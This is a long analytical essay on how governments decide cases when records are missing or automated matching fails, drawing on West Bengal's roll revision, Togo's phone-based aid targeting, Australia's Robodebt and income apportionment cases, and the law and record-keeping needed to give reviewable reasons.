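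Estimates of how many people lost their place on the roll depend on what is counted. Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR*, based on the state's answer to a freedom-of-information request, gives 76.0 million electors in 2024 and 64.5 million on 28 February 2026, a fall of 11.6 million. The February roll probably left out people whose cases were still undecided, more than half of whom later returned, so the fall is not a reliable count of removals. A petition to the Supreme Court put the deletions at about 9.1 million, including 2.7 million people whom judges removed. The other 6.4 million deletions never went before a judge. The Commission describes these as absent, relocated, dead or duplicate voters, and many surely were, since rolls are revised to remove such entries.

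On 27 May the Court unanimously upheld the electoral roll revision in Bihar, the test case for the rest, as Supreme Court Observer's *Revision of Electoral Rolls in Bihar* records. It held that the Commission had the power to carry out such revisions and that they served free and fair elections, according to News On AIR's *Supreme Court upholds legality of ECI's Special Intensive Revision of electoral rolls* (2026). The ruling left millions of individual appeals undecided.

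### What the 91% figure measures

By 7 August the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals. Of these, 75,443 (91%) ended with a voter included on the roll and 7,339 with a voter excluded. Bar and Bench reported in its headline that 91% of the names had been "restored", and counsel told the Supreme Court that more than 90% of decisions had favoured excluded voters (Jain 2026, *West Bengal SIR*).

The figure does not quite show that, because two kinds of appeal share the same queue. Removed voters appeal to get back on the roll, and objectors appeal to have someone else removed. When an objector loses, the voter stays on, and a clerk could well record the result as an inclusion. If objectors had filed 42% of the decided appeals, their share of all appeals filed, and lost every one, removed voters would have won about 40,700 of 48,000 cases, or 85%. If objectors had instead won all 7,339 of the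 exclusions, removed voters would have won every case. Their true success rate is probably high, but calculating it requires outcomes for each kind of appeal.

The decided cases are also not a fair sample. The Court had allowed people with urgent cases to ask for an early hearing, and the districts moved at very different speeds. Murshidabad, which had the most appeals of any district, had decided 595 out of 748,216 according to figures from late September, less than one in a thousand, compared with one in 30 for the state. The success rate among the first 80,000 appellants is therefore weak evidence about the two million still waiting, and weaker evidence about removed voters who never appealed.

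For months the parties disagreed about who had filed the appeals. In August, lawyers for the petitioners told the Court that removed voters had filed only about 700,000 of the 3.8 million appeals, and that the Commission or other objectors had filed the rest (Supreme Court Observer, *West Bengal SIR*). The Court ordered the Commission to produce a breakdown, which came in September and showed 2,221,118 appeals by excluded voters and 1,610,311 against inclusions (Roy, *SIR did not affect electoral results*). The petitioners' estimate for removed voters was about a third of the actual number. Adding one field to the appeal form to record who was filing, and publishing the totals, could have avoided the argument.

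The Commission has defended the 1.6 million appeals against inclusions by citing Supreme Court orders, according to the headline of Shrivastava (2026), *ECI Cites Supreme Court Orders To Justify Filing Of 16.10 Lakh Appeals*. Those orders did let election authorities challenge the judges' decisions. As a result, removed voters had to queue behind, or among, a huge number of cases brought by the body that had first doubted those voters.

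The tribunals decided about 43,000 appeals between the August and September counts, or some 850 a day. At that pace, the backlog of 3.7 million would take about twelve years to clear. On 23 November the Court ordered the tribunals to hear removed voters first and defer the appeals against inclusions, which it did not consider urgent, according to Roy's *West Bengal SIR*. That would cut the wait to about seven years if nothing else changed. The Court therefore also told the Commission to strengthen the tribunals, and gave priority to Kolkata, where municipal elections were approaching.

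Lawyers have told the Court that some voters removed from the roll can also no longer get subsidised food or a certificate of residence, and in November the Court asked the state government to respond to claims that people were losing rations and welfare, Jagran reported. If the claims are right, other offices have begun to treat absence from the roll as evidence about a person's identity or residence, though a contested deletion is very weak evidence of either.

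### Brazil's rural workers and the empty register

In West Bengal there was at least an old page to check, but for many rural workers in Brazil no entry was ever made. Law 8,213 of 1991 lets small farmers and fishers who work with their families draw a pension at 60 for men and 55 for women after 15 years of rural work, whether or not they paid monthly contributions. The national register of employment and contributions is good at showing what employers reported, but a woman who grew cassava on her family's plot for 30 years had no employer to report her work.

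The law still requires some written evidence because testimony alone is not enough, and Brazilian courts have come to accept documents that were not created to prove work. For example, a marriage certificate that lists the husband as a farmer can support his wife's claim. A clerk who knows the region can judge how much weight such a document deserves.

The National Social Security Institute (INSS) takes claims through a website and a phone app. Its software can grant or refuse some of them by checking government databases, without an official reading the file. These checks don't require machine learning. They work well when the register is complete. A worker whose employers reported 35 years of contributions can get a pension quickly, and staff have more time for harder cases.

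When the software refuses a claim because it finds no rural work in the register, its log may correctly show that it searched and found nothing. That does not help the farmer, because an empty result can mean that she did not do the work or that nobody recorded it. If the agency stores both cases as "requirement not met", an appeal body cannot later tell them apart, and an auditor cannot count how many refusals came from gaps in the register. Recording "no entry found" as a separate result would take almost no effort, and it would let the agency automate approvals while sending the empty cases to a person. This division seems sensible because a complete entry is much stronger evidence for paying than a missing entry is for refusing.

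### Togo's payments by predicted poverty

Togo had no social registry, a database of households and their living conditions, when the pandemic shut down much of its economy in April 2020. The government launched Novissi, a cash programme that people joined by dialling a short code on a mobile phone and that paid them through mobile payment accounts. The first phase was for informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, whom the government selected by the occupation on their voter registration. The rule was crude, but a refused applicant, such as a market trader whom the voter roll listed as a student, could understand it.

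For the later rural phase, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and academic researchers. They used satellite images and survey data to find Togo's 100 poorest cantons (local districts), then used a machine-learning model to estimate how poor each phone subscriber there was. The researchers had surveyed a sample of subscribers about their living conditions and trained the model to find patterns in call and payment records that went with poverty in that sample. They then used it to score everyone else, and the programme paid registered people whose estimated consumption fell below $1.25 a day.

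Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, measured how well a phone-data model targeted aid in Togo. Their main measure was the exclusion error, the share of people who should have received aid but did not. The model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic methods the government had considered. It increased them by 9% to 35% compared with methods that would have needed a full social registry, though this comparison was hypothetical because Togo had no such registry.

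These percentages are relative. If paying by place would have missed 60 of every 100 eligible people, a reduction of 4% to 21% would mean missing 47 to 58. The model did better than the realistic alternatives but still missed many poor people. It could not score people who had no phone or seldom used one, and they are likely to be among the poorest.

Officials could have shown a farmer who scored just above the cut-off both her score and the cut-off, but she would still not have known what to dispute. The data contain only the calls, messages and payments from which the model inferred how poor she was, and those records may be accurate. Proving that she is poor would not show that the programme had misapplied its own rule, which was to pay people with low scores. An appeal helps her only if an official may set the score aside and accept other evidence, such as a visit to her house or the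 word of a neighbour.

An auditor who has the stored scores, the threshold, the model and the survey used to train it can repeat the researchers' test and estimate how many poor people the programme missed, and in which groups. The Novissi records could therefore be used to judge the programme, but they are nearly useless for judging a single refusal.

Later work by the same team shows a limit to what the scores can do. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken and colleagues used a randomised trial of the Novissi payments. Surveys found that recipients had better food security and mental health and thought themselves better off, but the researchers did not find these effects when they used phone data instead. They think phone records don't pick up short-term changes well among rural people who were all fairly poor to begin with. This is a serious weakness for someone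 whose harvest has just failed, because she may use her phone much as she did in a better year.

### Whether an unexplained proxy beats no payment

The case for paying by phone score is that Togo needed to pay people within months, and building a registry takes years and a great deal of money. A programme that finds more of the poor than the available alternatives does more good, and the same trial suggests that the money helped. The farmer who missed out would probably have missed out under a cruder rule too, and an explanation would not have given her food. A secret formula also has an advantage over a published rule, because people cannot easily change their phone habits to qualify.

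By contrast, people can argue with a cruder rule. If the government pays everybody in the poorest cantons, a village can protest that its canton belongs on the list, and win for all its residents. People turned down by a score each have a separate grievance and no shared basis for pressing it. An emergency may justify using a proxy, but a government with a working proxy has less reason to build the registry, and it can keep using the emergency as a justification after the emergency ends.

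How much the lack of explanation matters depends on what the proxy decides. Novissi gave out new money that nobody yet had a settled claim to, so an unexplained error left a person no worse off than before. In West Bengal, a flag led to hearings and removals for people who already had a vote, and the Commission did not publish the rules behind it, though they were simple enough for anyone to follow. The argument from urgency does not seem to cover such cases. Even Novissi could have kept a modest share of its budget for people the score missed but a local official or charity could vouch for. The files on those people would also have started the registry that Togo lacked.

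## Who must prove what when a record is missing

When a missing record means that nobody can establish a fact, the burden of proof is the rule that decides which side loses. Suppose the pension scheme tells Mrs K that she had a job in a shop for six months in 2019, when its rules barred pensioners from paid work, and wants those months' pension back. The shop has since closed, and neither side has a payslip. On the same evidence, she keeps the money if the scheme has to prove that she worked, but repays it if she has to prove that she did not.

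The standard of proof is a separate rule about how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If an old neighbour writes that she often saw Mrs K behind the counter, and a tribunal thinks this makes it 60% likely that Mrs K worked there, the scheme has met the civil standard but not the criminal one.

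An official usually applies these rules long before a tribunal does, when deciding whether to send a demand. An agency can therefore shift the burden of proof in practice, without a change in the law, by programming its software to treat an unanswered letter as proof of a debt. Australia did this between 2015 and 2019 in the scheme known as Robodebt.

### How Robodebt filled the gaps

Australian benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the office that pays benefits. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year, and could speak to the recipient, read the file and use legal powers to get information from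 employers.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, described what replaced this work, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reprints the main passages. The department set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, and later added more years. Its software used fixed rules, not machine learning. It wrote to people whose own reports differed from the tax office's figure and asked them to confirm or correct that figure. If they accepted it, did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software divided the tax office's total equally among the fortnights in the period under review, often the employment dates given by the employer. It then recalculated their benefits and demanded the difference, and a 10% penalty could be added.

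To avoid this, people had to find payslips and bank statements up to five years old, which nobody had told them to keep. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand those documents itself. It may already have held some of them. A Centrelink worker told a journalist in 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that a person or employer had sent in earlier.

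### The averaging error

In a simplified example, a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. Her employer correctly reports $26,000 for the year. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
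| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | $150 |

Averaging makes it look as if she hid $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefit and received $450 too much each time. The apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights is $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty. She owes nothing, and both databases are accurate.

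If the employer had given the exact dates she worked, and the software had spread the $26,000 over only those 13 fortnights, it would have found no debt. But exact dates would not help a casual worker whose hours vary from week to week. Averaging can also hide a real debt. Someone on benefit all year who earned $200 every other fortnight and reported none of it was overpaid $50 in each of 13 fortnights, or $650 in all. Her average is $100 a fortnight, which is too little to reduce the benefit.

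Deanna Amato's test case led to the end of the scheme, and her situation was close to the first example. According to Austaxpolicy, she told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and then became a student. Centrelink averaged her income over all 26 fortnights and claimed she owed $2,754.

### The case for relying on the agency's figure

The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2018 that averaging used the best evidence available, and only where the customer had not taken the opportunity to provide information. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

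1. The person's reports and another database conflict.
2. The person has better evidence than the agency about which is right.
3. The agency asked her, and she did not answer.
4. The agency may therefore act on its own figure.

Databases that seem to conflict are often both correct. The woman in the table accurately reported her fortnightly income to Centrelink, and her employer accurately reported her yearly income to the tax office. The two reports disagreed only after the software converted the yearly figure into fortnightly ones. Likewise, the flight lists did not conflict with other records until HMRC treated them as evidence of emigration.

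The person is more likely to have the better evidence, since she knows when she worked and the agency cannot see her bank account. But her advantage shrinks as she loses papers and former employers close, and an agency with powers to demand records may get them more easily than she can. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a man had claimed help with the cost of his brother's funeral. His claim depended partly on whether siblings he had lost touch with were receiving benefits. The department could find that out and he could not, so the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the missing information should not count against him. This approach puts the burden on whoever can still get the evidence, even if someone else once had it.

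People also fail to answer for reasons unrelated to the debt. Centrelink sent Amato's letters to an old address, and she learned of the debt when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87 (Carney, 2019). The software treated an insufficient answer like no answer, so someone who sent all but one of her payslips could end up with an averaged figure.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow. An unanswered letter may be a good reason to ask the employer, but it does not make equal earnings every fortnight any more likely. The agency also had contrary evidence, because Amato had reported her income when she claimed. The Canberra Times reported that, in the agreed orders that ended her case, Justice Davies found "no probative material" for the assumption of equal earnings.

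### From 29 tribunal rulings to a second settlement

Officials had plenty of warning about averaging. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that it might not be consistent with the legislation. The next year's Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and wrongly said that the department would not change how it assessed income. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaged tax data as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy wrote that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following those decisions or appealing against them.

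It did neither, and conceded only in November 2019, just before Amato's case went to trial. Justice Murphy's declarations, which the government accepted, made decisions invalid where it had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person's earnings were steady. The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a higher count of 526,000 people, with 794,000 debts, for almost the same sum.

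The government refunded the debts it had collected, cancelled the rest and paid $112 million to settle the class action. Justice Murphy saw little evidence at the time that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or did not care whether it was. In June 2026, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). About 125,000 people should receive money, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*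 lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028.

### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to quote emails and briefing papers at length in its report to explain its conclusions. It recommended that the Australian Public Service Commission write standards for documenting important decisions and discussions. It also recommended that Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, record the data and assumptions behind its savings forecasts and the criteria for excluding any group from a compliance exercise.

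The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, under which people would have a clear route to review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. Two other recommendations are directly relevant to missing records. One would stop agencies from collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to. The other would restore the six-year limit on court action to recover debts, which Parliament abolished in 2016, and so spare both sides from arguing over records that have disappeared.

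In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, some only in principle (Services Australia, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The legal framework for automated decisions still does not exist. The Attorney-General's Department has consulted on it, and in July 2026 the government listed it among its AI safety priorities (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would carry out both recommendations on automated decisions (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). Agencies could have adopted most record-keeping standards already, because they do not need legislation.

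OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, already requires legislation to expressly authorise a system before it may make decisions under that legislation. At least one existing system is still in dispute. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier over IT errors and failures to apply the policy correctly. The department says it is fixing the software and training staff, but welfare advocates told Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, that it has not shown how it dealt with the unlawful decisions.

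### When nobody kept the dates

Matthew Chaplin's case was harder in one respect than Robodebt, where averaging was poor evidence and better evidence often existed. Chaplin received a youth benefit in 2014 and 2015 while working irregular hours at a grocery store. The store paid him each Thursday for the previous week, and his payslips listed his hours and pay but not the days he had worked. He had also reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, which the tribunal accepted was an honest mistake. In 2019 the department asked the store for the dates he had worked, but the store no longer had them.

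The law counted income in the fortnight when a person "first earned, derived or received" it, and the store's pay weeks did not match Centrelink's fortnights. Officials spread his pay across the days of each pay period, which produced a debt of $911.98. The government later conceded that this method, called income apportionment, was unlawful. It then counted his wages in the fortnight when he received them, which lowered the debt to $806.16.

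*Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) describes two readings of the law. Under the first, officials can recover money if they are not satisfied that the person was entitled to it. Under the second, they must be satisfied that the person was not entitled to it. The two readings lead to the same result when records are complete, but to opposite results when records are missing. Two of the three Federal Court judges allowed the department to use the date of payment. Justice Kennett dissented, arguing that each fortnight has a single correct answer, which cannot change because someone has lost a document. In Kennett's view, officials who could not establish that answer could not claim a debt.

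In June 2026 the High Court unanimously upheld the department's method. According to *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*, officials must count income in the earliest fortnight in which they can be satisfied that the person earned, derived or received it. This is much less harsh than Robodebt because it relies on a documented payday and could move Chaplin's wages by days, whereas averaging could move them by months. But Rudge and O'Donovan had warned that moving income between fortnights can also change the credits students build up in weeks of low earnings, and so the debt in every later fortnight.

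The government estimates that apportionment affected up to 1.7 million people and debts of about $2.9 billion. In 2025 Parliament passed a law that purports to validate both methods retrospectively, and the Department of Social Services now offers payments of up to $600 for each affected debt.

### Other ways to deal with a missing record

An agency can accept a sworn declaration, a signed statement that the person can go to prison for falsifying. Mrs K could swear that she did not work in 2019. HMRC used a weaker version when it let parents confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK. Dishonest people will sign too, but the agency will have a dated statement to check against later evidence. It can also check a random sample of declarations immediately.

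Witnesses can help when records never existed or have been destroyed. Brazil does not accept testimony alone as proof of rural work, perhaps because neighbours who all hope to claim benefits have a reason to vouch for one another. The United States is more lenient with veterans whose files burned in a 1973 fire at a federal records centre in St Louis, which destroyed some 16 to 18 million military personnel files. These veterans can support their claims with statements from people who served with them.

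American law also gives veterans the benefit of the doubt, so a claim succeeds when the evidence for and against it is about equal. If the government lost the file, courts expect it to take particular care in applying this rule and explaining a refusal. There is a good argument for lowering the standard of proof whenever the state lost the record, because an agency could otherwise benefit from its own carelessness. This would work only if the person could show who lost the file, so the agency would have to log what it destroys and when. The lower standard would not have helped Chaplin, because the missing dates were his employer's.

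The state can also rely on its own records instead of asking claimants for evidence. Under the second Robodebt settlement, people can receive $1,750 without submitting evidence if the government collected money from them on a debt calculated purely by income averaging. Those who never paid can receive $1,000, but must show that the demand caused them a loss.

Finally, the agency can keep paying until it has heard the person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court did not require a prior hearing for disability benefits, partly because those decisions were mostly based on medical reports, which it considered more reliable. By that reasoning, the case for holding a hearing first gets stronger as the agency's records get thinner.

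The pension scheme's software flagged 3,600 dead pensioners and 1,980 living ones. If the pension is $100 a month, waiting another month before stopping payments puts $360,000 into dead people's accounts, and the scheme can recover some of that money. The wait therefore costs at most about $180 for each living pensioner who would otherwise have missed a payment.

### The cost of letting people off

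The obvious objection is that fraud and error also cost money, and that anyone who gains from a missing payslip has a reason to lose it. The evidence supports part of this. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the Robodebt class action had debts that the department had calculated largely from their own payslips, bank statements and other information, and Justice Murphy thought their claims for repayment were weak. Chaplin had under-reported his income. When the government recalculated a sample of apportioned debts by payday, the total fell by only about 7%, so a rule that cancelled every debt with an imperfect record would have written off a lot of money that people probably owed.

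The 202,000, however, are people who answered the letters. Their cases show that asking questions can be worthwhile, but not that averaging was right about people who did not answer. The scheme also failed to save money. The government had expected to save about $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this matching, but Carney puts the total it has had to repay, write off or pay in settlements at $2.4 billion. Small old debts may not be worth pursuing even when they are real. The median debt affected by apportionment was $330, and the debts were 19 years old on average, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*.

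How sure an agency should be that someone owes money depends on how it weighs wrongly charging them against failing to collect a debt. Suppose a share *p* of a group owe the money, and wrongly taking a dollar is *k* times as bad as failing to collect one. Charging the whole group then does less harm than charging nobody only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is one half, the ordinary civil standard, if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 80% if wrongly taking a dollar from a person on benefit is four times as bad. An agency can estimate *p* by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the people who did not reply.

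The Royal Commission concluded from the results of the Robodebt pilot that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Some of the people affected may have owed a smaller sum, but a demand for an amount that is probably wrong does not meet even the civil standard of proof.

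## What a decision record must say

An agency that has proved its case still has to show an outsider how it did so, using only what somebody wrote down about the decision. Explanations and reasons are easily confused. An explanation describes how an outcome came about, while reasons are the grounds that justify it. For Mrs K, the explanation is that a program matched her name and birth year to a dead woman's and stopped her pension. The reason is that a pension ends at death and Mrs K had died. The explanation is true, but the reason fails because she is alive.

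Anyone could follow Robodebt's income averaging, but it was no reason to believe that a person had earned the same amount every fortnight. An agency can therefore hand over its code and logs without giving reasons for its decisions.

It also matters when the agency wrote its reasons. Suppose Mrs K complains in June, and an officer who had nothing to do with the March decision replies that the scheme stopped her pension because it held too little proof of her identity. That might have been a fair ground for writing to her, but nobody thought of it in March. If a tribunal lets the scheme rely on it, Mrs K must answer a case about her identity when she came to prove that she is alive. Even an honest officer might give such a reason, because people who have to defend an outcome tend to look for whatever supports it.

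An agency could save staff time by keeping the evidence and writing full reasons only when somebody objects, since most people never ask for them. But a reader can't tell an accurate later account from a rationalisation, as Brandes points out, unless other records from the time bear it out.

### Reasons in American, English, Australian and EU law

Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have judged an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Under *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a court that finds those grounds too thin to review asks the agency for a fuller explanation and does not build a new record itself. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the government had ended a programme that deferred deportation for people brought to the country as children. Nine months later a new secretary offered further reasons, and the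 Supreme Court refused to consider them. An agency may elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision, but it may not replace its reasons during a case.

English law has no general duty to give reasons, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, but particular statutes often require them, and withholding them for a serious decision can be unlawful. Judges are wary of reasons substituted after the decision. In *Ermakov*, a 1990s case, the Court of Appeal would not let Westminster council defend a refusal of housing on a different ground from the one in its letter to the applicant.

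Australian common law imposes no general duty to give reasons either, but a statute lets many people affected by federal decisions request them in writing. The Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires such reasons to set out the findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. This would help Mrs K, because the scheme would have to record its finding that she had died and cite evidence for it. The weakness is that officials often write the reasons only after someone requests them.

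The European Union requires its own institutions to state reasons, and its Court of Justice treats an inadequate statement as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. National agencies mostly follow national rules on reasons, but they must also respect the rights to an explanation that EU law gives people.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions, and the Court of Justice defined this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. Neither a complex formula nor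 a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The pension scheme could meet this standard by telling Mrs K that it compared two details, and that her pension would not have changed if the death register had shown a different birth year. It could say this truthfully only if it had kept the rule it applied and both entries it compared. Even then, the explanation would not be evidence that she was the woman in the death register.

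Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that officials base on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for public benefits. The person affected has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

Neither right would cover every version of Mrs K's case, even if she lived in the EU. The AI Act's preamble excludes programs that only execute rules written by people, so Article 86 probably does not cover simple matching. The GDPR right would cover her, because no person took part in the decision. But if an officer had properly checked the match before approving it, the decision would no longer be fully automated, and she would have to rely on national law on giving reasons. The Court's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling narrows this gap by treating a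 score as itself a decision when the recipient relies on it heavily.

### Reviewability, from purchase to audit

Cobbe and colleagues modelled reviewability on how English judges examine a decision process. They broke an automated process into four stages and asked what an agency should record at each. The examples in the right-hand column apply their stages to the pension scheme.

| Stage | Steps | A record that would matter to Mrs K |
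|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Minutes of the meeting that chose to stop payments before contacting anyone |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | A test of the matching rule on pensioners known to be alive |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The rule in force that night, the two entries, and the missed payments |
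| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | The error rate an auditor found and what the scheme changed afterwards |

Commissioning covers everything that brings a system into existence, so its records include board minutes, consultants' reports, tender documents, contracts and risk assessments. Managers, not programmers, are responsible at this stage. HMRC's Child Benefit checks went wrong partly here, when a workshop moved the payroll check without formally assessing the effect on eligible families.

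The model-building stage applies even to a hand-written matching rule, which needs no training. In West Bengal, converting Bangla names into English spelling was pre-processing. The decision-making stage covers what the software and staff did in a particular case and what happened to the person afterwards. Much of this evidence comes from event logs, covered in a later section. Records from the investigation stage show whether anyone looked for errors and who learned of the results.

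Cobbe and colleagues want records to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will review them. Their framework does not require an agency to record everything, and they warn that too much information can hide a problem, just as too little can. The framework gives an agency a good method for deciding what to keep, but it doesn't specify what a clerk or programmer should put in the record of one person's case. Brandes tries to fill that gap.

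### Ten questions about a stopped pension

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and supports four uses by a reader who has only the record and the items it cites. The reader must be able to explain why the person received a given status, tell what that status can and cannot be relied on for, re-derive the decision or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses and justifies each by showing which use fails if the record leaves it unanswered.

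Suppose the pension scheme adopts a form with ten boxes, and a program rejects any form with an empty box. Both invented records below would pass.

| Question | Useless record | Sufficient record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was asserted, and by whom? | Status change, by system | The matching program asserted on 3 March that Mrs K is the woman in death entry 5531 |
| 2. Why was this not already settled? | Data discrepancy | The entries share only a name and a birth year, and neither has an identity number |
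| 3. On what material was it decided? | Official records | Copies of both entries: Mrs K lives in the hill district, and the dead woman died on 9 January in the port. Nobody contacted Mrs K or looked at her payment history |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Pension scheme | Program version 4.2, with no human check, as the payments manager authorised last June |
| 5. Under which rule, applied how? | Pension rules | Rule 12 ends a pension at death. The program treats the same name and birth year as proof of identity |
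| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | Stopped | Pension stopped from April until Mrs K shows that she is alive |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Not applicable | That Mrs K is dead for any other office's purposes, or that the scheme overpaid her |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Data remain valid | Entry 5531 is correct and refers to Mrs K |
| 9. Can a reader repeat the decision? | Yes | Yes, by running version 4.2 on the two copied entries |
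| 10. Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | Contact the office | At any branch, with proof of identity, on the ground that she is not the woman in entry 5531. She can then appeal to the pensions tribunal within 60 days |

Mrs K can use the details in the second record's third answer to rebut the reported death, and she can find out where to take her proof from the tenth. The tribunal can see that the program compared two details and ignored a third, the address. A health office that receives the status "stopped" can see from the seventh answer that it should not cancel her card. The admission that nobody contacted her is the most useful line to her lawyer, so it is also the one the scheme is most likely to leave out.

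The scheme could produce such records with little extra work. When its software flags 5,580 people in a month, the answers to questions 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 will be nearly the same for all of them, so the software can fill them in. Repeated wording does no harm if the same rule decided every case. The software must also copy each person's two entries, which it already has.

The second question has a weak point. Brandes requires a decision record only where something was unsettled, and otherwise considers an ordinary event log enough. A scheme that treats a name and a birth year as proof of identity could count the matter as settled and keep only the log. That assumption is what went wrong in Mrs K's case. A safer rule would require a decision record whenever an agency takes away something a person already has.

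### Which faults a format check can catch

Brandes distinguishes four properties that people often confuse. Conformance covers what a program can check, such as whether the required boxes are filled in and consistent with each other. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. Fidelity is whether the record is true, and merits are whether the decision was right. A sufficient record must have both adequacy and fidelity, but it can still describe a bad decision, as Mrs K's does.

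If a manager later changed the fourth answer and wrote that an officer had checked the match by hand, the record would still pass the format check and would look better. Only evidence outside the record, such as a log the manager could not edit, could expose the change.

To test which defects programs can detect, Brandes wrote a machine-readable template, called a schema, and three invented records about a dataset label, permission to publish an image and a change in a clinical trial registry. Brandes then made 164 altered copies of the records, each with one defect. Validation against the schema rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, of which 60 had an emptied answer, 23 lacked a field specific to their subject and 30 had parts that contradicted each other. Three further checks caught all 113.

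Those numbers reflect the design of the test, since Brandes wrote the template, the defects and the checks. The test does prove that some bad records can get through. The schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields that carry the answers were blank. A record that falsely turned a split vote into a unanimous one passed all four checks. A truthful record of a misapplied rule also passed all four, although a reader could find that error by applying the rule to the evidence. Brandes also found that the example records supplied with the schema passed every check even though five unrelated fields contained identical text about how to challenge a decision.

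Brandes also examined real records from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict content. A public database holds more than 4.7 billion of these statements. Its format has room for full answers to four of the ten questions and partial answers to two. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms, and in 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for facts with the French word for "empty". None of the statements included instructions for challenging the decision, though the law requires platforms to give these to the affected user, so the notices sent to users may have been more complete.

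A language model graded the 25 statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. All but two of the statements came from the same day, and none was a government decision. Nobody has tested whether claimants or judges do better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one. The ten questions are therefore one researcher's well-argued checklist, but agencies can easily try them on their own files.

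### When a language model drafts the reasons

A language model could fill all ten boxes in good prose even if no one had thought about the case. The value of its draft depends on the order of events. If an official decides to refuse a claim, notes the grounds and asks the model to turn them into a letter, the reasons are the official's own. If the official only asks for a refusal letter based on the file, the model chooses the grounds. If the model recommends the refusal and explains it in the same answer, the reasons exist before the official decides, but they may not describe what produced the recommendation.

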